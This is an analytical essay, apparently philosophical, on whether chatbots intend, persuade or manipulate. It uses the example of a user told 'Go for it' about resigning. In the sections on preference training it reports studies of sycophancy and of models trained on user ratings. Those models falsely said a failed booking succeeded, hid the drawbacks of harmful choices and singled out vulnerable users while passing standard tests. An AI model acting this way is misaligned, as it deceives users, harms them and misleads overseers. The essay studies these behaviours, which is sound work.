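*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testable definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car.

Suppose the insurance payment is worth 50 to Bob and the garage is worth 10. Burning the garage gains him 40, and leaving it alone gains him 0. If he were going to get the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him 50, so he would no longer want to burn it. He therefore intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0, and he would still start the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that the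 fire would destroy it.

In symbols, let *a* be what the agent did, *b* an alternative, *o* the outcome and EU the agent's expected utility, a measure of how good it expects an action to be. The agent intended *o* if, for some *b*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *o* guaranteed).

The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. In that case, we have to guarantee all the outcomes that make a difference, and only those, at the same time.

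We do not know a chatbot's utilities, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral definition of intention, in which a researcher fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that picks the best action however the circumstances change, given a further assumption about how it handles ties.

The behavioral version can show that an agent's aim is not what it seems. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of the level, and researchers trained an AI agent that reliably went there. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there.

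Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, using a system prompt that gave it the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that a banana was a great choice, but when the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" and did not intend to make them say "apple".

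Another of their examples involved no special instruction. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. If they are right, a chatbot can intend to change what someone does even when nobody has told it to.

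The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. However, the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have revealed what the instructions were for or led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

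Ward and colleagues present these exchanges as demonstrations, and a chatbot may answer differently on another run. Their behavioral definition is also very broad, as they acknowledge. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is already warm would pass the test for intending to warm the room. They think the definition suits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent.

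### Testing the reply to Maya

An experimenter could apply the test to Maya by adding "I resigned this morning, and I can't go back" to her original question. If the chatbot then left out "Go for it", that would show very little, because there would be nothing left to urge her to do and any system that produced relevant text would make the same change.

"Your plan is strong" is more informative, because a plan does not become weaker when someone resigns. Suppose the chatbot calls the plan strong while Maya is undecided but calls it risky once she has resigned. That would suggest the praise was a means of getting her to resign. If it praises the plan equally in both cases, the praise probably had another explanation.

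A single added sentence could affect the reply in other ways, as the explosives example shows, so the experiment needs several versions of the question.

| Added to Maya's question | What it fixes | What less praise for the plan would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "I told my sister about this today" | Nothing relevant | Extra detail changes the reply |
| "I resigned this morning, and I can't go back" | Her resignation | The praise was partly meant to get her to resign |
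| "I'll be just as happy if you criticize it" | Her pleasure in the reply | The praise was partly meant to please her |

The experimenter would run each version several hundred times, because the software chooses words partly at random. Raters who did not know which version had produced a reply would record whether it praised the plan. Suppose 80% of replies to the first version praised the plan, compared with 78% for the second and 30% for the third. These made-up figures would suggest that the chatbot aimed to please Maya and had no aim concerning her job. If it had both aims, fixing only one might make no difference, so the experimenter should also include a version that fixes both. The experimenter should then try other wordings, other decisions and plans of different quality.

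Even a large drop in the second version could have an innocent explanation. Someone who has just resigned may need to hear about risks more urgently than someone still thinking about it, so a good adviser might change emphasis without having tried to push her before. To check, the experimenter could ask the chatbot only to rate the plan from 1 to 10, which leaves less room for a change of emphasis.

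Some people would want to know how the model produced the praise. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. They distinguish this from an incentive, which exists if a behavior would have increased the system's reward in training, even if the system never acts on it. They note that there is no agreed way to tell when a system is planning, and that a language model's picture of the world is usually implicit, but they suggest that examining a model's internal activity may help. In Maya's case, researchers could look for activity that represents her resigning, suppress it and see whether the praise disappears.

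### Chatbots told to persuade

The banana prompt gave GPT-4 a goal, but nobody told Maya's chatbot to change her mind. Much of the recent evidence on persuasion comes from studies in which researchers instructed models to persuade.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured attempts to persuade instead of successes. They told one model to argue for a claim while another played a person whose initial belief in it was between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 claims ranged from harmless facts to seriously harmful ideas. They found that many leading models often tried to persuade even on harmful topics. In several of the exchanges they print, the persuading model takes up the other model's objection and argues around it, which suggests that it is doing more than reciting a prepared speech.

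The study defines an attempt as content with the "apparent goal" of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The judge reads the conversation to decide whether it contains an attempt. The results therefore mainly measure persuasion in the content sense, and a model that had only learned what persuasive letters look like could get the same score.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to testing for goals. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers prompted the model with a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without telling it to use those tactics. They measured how often the tactics appeared and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behavior.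 A model given only the goal must find its own means. If it consistently finds means that suit the goal, that is better evidence of goal-directedness than using tactics it was told to use.

The franchise company's chatbot is instructed to talk visitors into opening bakeries, and it may well keep pursuing that goal for the whole conversation, as Bratman's account requires. Assuming that it wants a visitor to open a bakery would help to predict its replies. The chatbot would probably also pass the causal test, as GPT-4 did with the banana. Getting the goal from the company does not rule out an intention, because a salesperson who pushes extended warranties on a manager's orders still intends to sell them.

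The general claim that chatbots have no intentions is therefore doubtful, at least for chatbots with instructions like these. But a critic who denies that the chatbot persuaded Maya needs only the narrower claim that *this* chatbot, which was answering an open question and had no instruction to persuade, did not intend to change her mind. That claim is much more plausible, though the heart attack example is a reason to test it.

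### The character, the model or no one

Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles. A system prompt sets the scene, often with a helpful assistant as one of the characters, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. They compare the model to an improvising performer who has not settled on a single character in advance. In their view, the character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but it makes little sense to say that the chatbot literally has them. The simulator behind it (the model, the software that picks tokens from its output and the interface) has no goals.

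If they are right, perhaps only a character, a cheerful career adviser, intended Maya to resign, just as Iago intends to ruin Othello but the actor playing him does not. But Iago can ruin only other characters, while Maya is a real person who resigned. A fictional adviser's intention cannot explain why she received that text unless something in the real system kept the text consistent with that intention.

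Shanahan and colleagues reject attributing the intention to a base model, which has had only the first stage of training and can play almost anyone. They are less sure about models with further training, and say the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down there. If a company trains a model to produce much the same assistant in nearly every conversation, the assistant's habits are also the trained model's habits. Shanahan and colleagues also accept that the distinction matters less when the role has real effects. For example, someone who sends money to a swindler played by a chatbot still loses the money.

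In the banana case, however, any intention belonged to the chatbot, which as defined here includes its instructions, rather than to the model alone. Without the system prompt, the same model would have had no reason to steer a conversation about breakfast towards bananas. The same would be true of the franchise company's chatbot and its efforts to get people to open bakeries.

Maya's chatbot had no such instruction. If regenerating its reply produced a cheerful adviser one time and a cautious one the next, neither the model nor the chatbot as a whole would have had a settled aim for her. In that case, no one would have intended to change her mind, although the cheerful adviser might still seem to want her to resign, but only in the way a fictional character wants things.

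## Influence that does not depend on intention

Preference training could justify saying that the chatbot's reply encouraged Maya to resign, even if the chatbot has no intentions and nobody else intended her to resign. This training adjusts a chatbot according to how people rate its replies. A sunny morning might also have influenced her, but sunny mornings do not occur because of how they affect people's plans. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases as manipulation, because the algorithms that choose posts and videos seemed to manipulate people without anyone meaning them to.

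### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

Most definitions of manipulation include a purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define it as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* explains that, for the philosopher Robert Noggle, manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need not realize they are manipulating anyone, but they must be trying to achieve something and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne holds that a motive is enough, even one the manipulator does not recognize. If a friend who wanted Maya's job praised her plan for that reason, but never admitted it even in private, Manne could still call the praise manipulative.

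Definitions of manipulation that require intention are hard to apply to algorithms. In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues tentatively favor changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines. They explain why in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog. In their hypothetical example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing users extremist videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some users sympathize with the videos and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. Something appears to have manipulated the horrified users, even though the engineer had no idea this would happen and the algorithm does not seem to have intentions.

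Anne Barnhill and Allen Wood define manipulation by how it affects its target instead. Barnhill says, roughly, that it makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of some ideal, and Wood says that it gets around or subverts the person's rational choice. Definitions like these can cover the algorithm, but they also cover cases that aren't manipulation. Suppose a streak of dried mud on the pavement looks like a crack, and a pedestrian steps over it. The mud has given the pedestrian a false belief without manipulating them.

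Saying that only people can manipulate would also exclude the algorithm, and it would not solve the problem, as another example from Pepp and colleagues shows. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks a lot like his ex-partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger is a person and has aroused a desire in Daniel that bypasses his reasoning, but has not manipulated him.

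### Why the behavior occurs

Pepp and colleagues propose a condition that distinguishes the algorithm from the stranger. A behavior or feature manipulates people only if it tends to influence them in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and is there partly because of this tendency. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose. The effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger's face looks as it does, and pedestrians' tendency to step over cracks does not explain why the mud looks like one.

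The condition does not require a mind. Some orchids look so much like female insects that males try to mate with them and carry away pollen. Orchids that resembled the females more closely left more offspring, so the flowers look as they do partly because their appearance fools insects, even though orchids have no intentions.

Pepp and colleagues state their condition only for manipulation. We extend it here to persuading and encouraging. The result is the function sense of "it encouraged her", in which the chatbot produced the text partly because such text tends to have that effect. We drop the clause about bypassing rational decision-making, because a page of accurate sums can persuade someone without bypassing it. To say that a reply persuaded Maya in this sense, we also have to show that it changed her mind, since "persuade" includes success.

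The function sense applies differently to a model trained only on text, a model with preference training and a chatbot told to persuade.

### A model trained only on text

Carroll and colleagues note that novels and other training texts contain manipulation, which a model can learn to imitate. These texts also contain plenty of encouragement. People write "Go for it" partly because it tends to encourage readers, which helps explain why the phrase is common and therefore why a model trained on their writing gives it a high probability.

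But the connection is remote. A museum might display a 1950s cigarette advertisement whose wording an agency chose because it sold cigarettes. The museum displays it because it is typical of the period, and would do so even if it now put every visitor off smoking. Training on text is similar, because the algorithm rewards the network for predicting what people wrote, regardless of how the words affected readers. The phrase's effect explains why English speakers use it, but does little to explain why a model trained only on text would produce it for Maya.

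Text that looks designed to please can come from imitation alone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from models trained only to predict text to the released ones. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every model trained only to predict text shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Mentioning an answer without endorsing it produced at least half the shift that a professor's suggestion did. These models had not yet been trained to please users, but had probably learned from human writing that an answer someone has just suggested, especially an expert, is likely to come next.

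### How preference training changes the odds

Preference training makes people's reactions part of the explanation much more directly. In a simplified form of it, the developers look for probabilities that earn a high average reward but do not move too far from the model's old ones. A number β sets how heavily moving away counts against the new probabilities. The best compromise is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β),

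where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp is the exponential function. After multiplying, one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has only two possible replies to Maya, "Your plan is strong. Go for it" and "How long would your savings last?", and at first gives each a probability of 0.5. The reward model scores the praise 1 point higher. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of praise by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The even odds become 7.4 to 1, so the probability of praise rises to 7.4/8.4, or about 88%.

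A smaller β lets the same difference in reward have more effect, and the starting point matters too:

| β | Praise starts at 50% | Praise starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 36% |

Maya sees "Go for it" partly because replies like it scored well. The formula describes an ideal case that real training only approximates.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common kind of preference training. The paper's β is the inverse of the one here, so 0.5 becomes 2.) On questions that reveal a user's mistaken belief, gentle training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few agreeing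 replies with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting replies earn more on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The same kind of training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and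 less on others, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

Not all sycophancy in released chatbots comes from preference training, either. Yao and colleagues also replied to the models' correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three text-only models that they could score on this mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave up its answers more often. Tülu 3 models gave in most after training on example replies, then less after preference training. OLMo 2 models gave in more after every stage. These were mostly small models answering with a single letter, so the pattern might differ in the chatbots that most people use. Still, showing that a chatbot gives in because raters liked it requires checking whether it already gave in before preference training.

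### Pleasing people and changing their minds

Rewarding a model for pleasing people is different from rewarding it for changing their minds. If raters like "Your plan is strong" because it is warm, any confidence it gives readers is a side effect. In the function sense, the reply then pleases Maya but does not persuade her.

Replies that please people can change their minds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In posts where members of a Reddit forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

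In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it and read an AI reply that either took their side (the sycophantic reply) or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves more in the right, by about 2 points on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points, yet they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality. The other participants got replies that did not take their side, and part of the difference may come from those replies leading some of them to doubt themselves.

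This shows that the same replies can both please people and change their minds, but not whether one effect explains the other. People may have liked the replies for their friendliness and become more confident as a by-product. Or they may have liked the replies for convincing them that they had been right all along. In that case, the change of mind would be part of the reason for the high rating, and a chatbot trained on such ratings would persuade people in the function sense.

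It also matters whose mind the reply changes. A paid rater comparing two replies to Maya's question has no job to leave on her behalf, so "Go for it" could earn a high rating by convincing the rater that the advice is sound, but not by getting the rater to resign. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which preference training led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Models trained this way produce convincing text partly because it convinces people, which supports saying that a chatbot can have the function of persuading people that its answers are right. It would have the function of getting people to resign only if the reward in training depended on what users did next.

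### Training on what users do next

Williams and colleagues built such a case. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked the chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and then decided. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot. With training, the chatbot began to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

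In the function sense, this chatbot encouraged its users to act, because its replies became more common partly by getting users to act. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting is unrealistic, since smoking is unlikely to make someone rate a chatbot more highly in the same conversation. But a company could deliberately reward a chatbot for what its users do, like the recruitment firm that trains its chatbot on the number of users who leave their jobs.

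In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful exchanges from the training data, the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The two kinds of reply had nothing in common in their wording, but both avoided poor ratings, which is good evidence that their effect on ratings explained them.

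Training can also produce influence aimed at particular people. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated conversations about personal problems, in which only 2% of users were likely to reward it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving other users appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original model.

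No real users took part in these experiments, so they show what training on ratings can teach a chatbot but don't measure how often commercial chatbots learn it.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. Training had made harmful advice common because it earned good ratings, but the model nearly always justified this advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. If it does here, the model's aim was to help the user, while the function of its advice was to win a good rating. The causal test of intention changes the question put to a finished model, but to find a function we have to ask how the model would reply if it had been trained differently.

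### Chatbots told to persuade

A system prompt that tells a chatbot to persuade does not by itself make its text persuasive. A model may respond to "Talk visitors into opening a bakery" by imitating what salespeople write, whether or not it works. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several such instructions in conversations about British politics. Models that appealed to people's moral values because the researchers had told them to were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

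The effect of an instruction can still explain a chatbot's text if someone keeps the instruction because it works. Suppose a franchise company tries ten system prompts and keeps the one with which the most visitors sign a lease. Visitors then see this prompt's replies partly because such replies get people to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues made this connection much more direct by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This is the clearest case of the function sense, because the software chose each reply for its expected effect on the person's opinion. With the open models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points on average.

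They also trained the open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but saw no clear improvement. Developers can evidently train a chatbot on text that has persuaded people and still not make it more persuasive. The function sense requires that text of this kind actually tends to persuade, so the developers' hope that it would is not enough.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

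Carroll and colleagues write that definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on a definition, because each dimension causes difficulties.

A training incentive to influence people is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It isn't necessary because an untrained network that produces random text could, with extremely low probability, produce something manipulative. It isn't sufficient because a system may never learn to influence people, even if doing so would earn it more reward. A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent may count accidents, but nobody agrees on how to measure intent. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that takes random actions and happens to do something covert and harmful that its training rewards. It seems premature to them to call this manipulation,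 because the system does not do it consistently.

Pepp and colleagues' condition handles this case well without mentioning intent. The system first produces the behavior by chance, so the effect does not help to explain that first occasion. If training rewards the behavior because of its effect and the system then repeats it, the effect does help to explain the later occasions. The condition therefore requires more than an incentive, since the influence must actually have shaped what the system does, but it does not require an intention.

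Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. On this account, influence that people do not know about is manipulation, which Susser and colleagues also define as covert.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who does not plan to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisements manipulate her although they hide nothing. They do not coerce her either, so an influence that someone knows about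 and does not assent to is not necessarily coercion. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a target could stop it from being manipulation just by seeing through it. He thinks this would make too much depend on the target and too little on what the manipulator does.

To judge whether a chatbot harmed someone, we have to decide what to compare that person with. Even if Maya is worse off after resigning, the chatbot may not have harmed her, because she might have resigned anyway and planned less carefully. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but point out that choosing the comparison involves value judgments. We could compare Maya with someone who asked no one, someone who asked a friend or someone who used a different chatbot.

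### Klenk's careless influence

Klenk's own account treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. A friend who wants Maya to resign and flatters her because flattery works has manipulated her in this sense, even if opening a bakery is an excellent idea. Klenk does not think such influence is always wrong. Parents, for example, often get small children to do things without trying to show them the reasons.

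This account still requires an aim. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a later version, the indifference view, which requires only that the influence is not accidental and explains this by function instead of intention. A website's design, for example, can serve a function that nobody intended. The view is therefore close to that of Pepp and colleagues, but its criterion is whether revealing reasons played any part in the choice of method, whereas theirs is whether the influence bypasses reason.

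The two questions can have different answers. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained scored replies only by how much they would probably change a person's opinion. The replies it favored for the open models contained more factual claims, so they did not obviously bypass reason. But the software would have chosen an insult instead if the reward model had predicted that it would change opinions more. On the indifference view, such a chatbot could be manipulative even when everything it tells people is true and relevant. This view identifies a real risk, because nothing in the selection would keep the claims true if false ones persuaded better. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

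Whether the training of Maya's chatbot was indifferent to reasons depends on why raters liked its replies. It was indifferent if they gave high ratings to praise with or without reasons. If they preferred replies that explained why a plan was strong or weak, the training was not indifferent, and someone who calls the chatbot manipulative would need another argument.

### A hit song and a bestselling diary

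The explanatory condition should also give sensible results for things other than AI. Suppose a radio station plays a song fifty times a week because it makes listeners want to hear it again. The tune does this by sticking in their heads, which seems to bypass their reasoning, and the station plays it partly for that effect. Under the condition that Pepp and colleagues state, the song could count as manipulating its listeners, which sounds much too strong.

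Carroll and colleagues' point about assent helps here, because most people who turn on a pop station know that the songs are catchy and are happy with that, whereas Zaire never agreed to see advertisements for baby products. It seems best to use the condition only to exclude accidents like the mud and the stranger, and to decide on other grounds whether an influence that meets it is manipulation, persuasion or just entertainment.

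The condition also distinguishes among the song's effects. If its lyrics tell people to quit their jobs and a few listeners do, the song encouraged them in both the content sense and the effect sense. But the station would have played it just as often if nobody had quit, so in the function sense the song encourages people to keep listening and does not encourage them to quit their jobs.

A bestselling book can satisfy the condition even if its author never meant to persuade anyone. Suppose the political commentator's heirs publish the private diary that contains the argument against the tax, and it becomes a bestseller because the readers it convinces recommend it to friends. A new reader finds it in a shop and changes their mind about the tax. The diary's tendency to persuade explains why the copy was in the shop but not why the diary is worded as it is, because the commentator would have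 written the same words even if nobody would ever read them.

The chatbot that chose from 12 replies was partly like the bookshop, since the reward model affected which reply reached the person but not the wording of the 12. Preference training goes further by changing which replies the model is likely to write. The raters hadn't rated the exact reply that Maya received, which may have been new, but their ratings made that kind of reply more common. So anyone who says that the reply encouraged her in the function sense has to name the kind and the effect that led raters to score it highly.

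## Arguments for and against describing chatbots in human terms

Even if everyone agrees that the reply urged Maya on and made her more likely to resign, a critic can object to the sentence "The chatbot encouraged Maya to resign" because readers will infer more from it. The objection is to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as beliefs, intentions or feelings, to something that is not human.

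In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues sort 21 risks of treating AI systems as human-like into five groups. People may trust a chatbot's answers too readily, become attached to it, or let it take over their decisions and skills. They may also blame it, or feel that they owe it something. The last group covers companies and public institutions, where human-like presentation can help manipulate people and weaken oversight.

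Freire and colleagues admit that few of the studies they reviewed changed how human-like an AI system seemed and measured the result. Much of the other evidence is observational. For example, researchers who analyzed 582 posts by users of the companion app Replika found that some users put the chatbot's apparent needs before their own. The posts are evidence of such attachment, but they cannot establish that human-like descriptions caused it.

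### Seeing a mind behind the words

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify. It is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, warns that even people who know they are dealing with a machine can come to believe that it has a mind.

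Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind that fluent language gives "linguistic pareidolia", after the way people see faces in clouds. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and until recently machines could not do it. People also see minds where there are no words. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched an animation of triangles and circles and described a chase and a fight.

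Our impression that a chatbot has a mind is therefore poor evidence that it has one. The chatbot may still have one, since the same tendency leads us to see minds in other people, who do have them. The objection to "encouraged" is that a writer who uses it seems to settle an open question without arguing for an answer.

But we often use verbs for human actions without deciding whether the thing we are describing has a mind. A doctor says that a test "found" an infection, and a detective says that a crime scene "suggests" a struggle. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, discusses the sentence "The calculator says that 87x9 = 783". A sceptic in the book considers this loose talk, because calculators don't really say anything, and the book does not claim to refute that view. Still, sceptics and their opponents both understand the sentence, and neither has to believe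 that the calculator has opinions.

A figure of speech is harmless when nobody would take it literally, as when we say that a crime scene tells us something. But many users attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, according to research that Freire and colleagues cite, and people who use the models more attribute more of it. "The chatbot wanted her to resign" could therefore mislead people in a way that "the test found an infection" could not. "The chatbot encouraged her to resign" falls somewhere between the two.

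Peter, West and Riemer (2025) say in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* that language models lack true empathy but genuinely display human-like qualities, so calls to avoid anthropomorphizing them "will fall flat". If they are right, some human words accurately describe a chatbot's behavior, whatever process produces it. We can tell that a reply is encouraging by reading it, just as we can tell that a letter is polite.

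This defense covers only words that describe behavior. Peter and colleagues also write that chatbots are poised to be much better than people at deception. Deceiving someone usually means intending to mislead them, and a reader cannot establish that intent from a transcript alone.

### Verbs that turn their subject into an agent

In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Freire and colleagues think such sentences may strengthen anthropomorphism, though they doubt that grammar is a proper cause of it. They suggest that researchers make themselves the subject instead. For example, researchers could replace "ChatGPT performs at a human level" with a statement that they observed its outputs scoring about as well as people's answers. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie recommend similar changes in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published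 by Tech Policy Press. They accept that the new phrases may feel awkward at first, but expect people to get used to them.

Researchers also describe language models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such terms were common and becoming more so. They consider the assumptions behind these terms often useful but sometimes limiting. For example, researchers may assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language.

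Grammar can affect how readers judge people. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave participants one of two accounts of an accident at a dinner table. In one, Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled" as she reached for her napkin. Readers of the first account blamed her more and thought she should pay more.

There is some evidence of a similar effect with AI. In a dissertation that included eye-tracking experiments, Petersen (2025) found that after reading sentences with AI systems as agents, people more easily processed sentences that paired an AI system with a verb that normally takes a living subject. They also held AI systems more responsible for good and bad outcomes.

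Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Their 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

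The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including whom people held responsible for harm and whether they feared losing control of AI. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favored the hypothesis that the wording made no difference for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

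The remaining 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and afterwards had a clearly worse view of its effect on society, so a single reading session can change opinions. However, those articles hardly changed how responsible people held users and developers, so this check doesn't show that the experiment could have detected a shift in blame. Hou and colleagues also point out that years of reading human-like descriptions might have a larger effect than one session.

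### Moving blame from the company to its product

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that human-like wording in policy can blur responsibility. For instance, some legislation describes tools that "make" consequential decisions. "The chatbot encouraged Maya" raises a similar worry because it does not mention the company.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this with 122 students. The students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, which put several people in the hospital and killed one. In the first version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the second, which used the passive, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

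On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at an average of 72 in the first version and 69 in the second, and the AI's at 50 and 49. These averages don't support the objection. But the ratings were very unevenly spread, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that also accounted for the students' experience with AI. In that analysis, the first version lowered the company's rating, and it raised the AI's among students with little experience. This is weak evidence, and the two versions also differed in content, since only the first called the recommendation an error.

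The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answers. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Joo in which people who saw an AI system as having a more human-like mind blamed it more. They also tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. If people have 100 points of blame to divide, any points they give the AI are unavailable to the company. Blame need not be limited in this way, since two thieves who commit a theft together can each be fully to blame for it.

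In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people also rated each party separately. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When another version included the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal too. Including the developer lowered their causal ratings for the user but not for the AI. So people can see both an AI system and its developer as major causes of harm. But these experiments did not compare different wordings of the same event, so they do not show that wording is harmless.

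A writer worried about hiding the company can name it, as in "OpenAI's chatbot encouraged her". Replacing "encouraged" with a more mechanical verb would still leave the company unnamed.

### Inviting people to trust it too much

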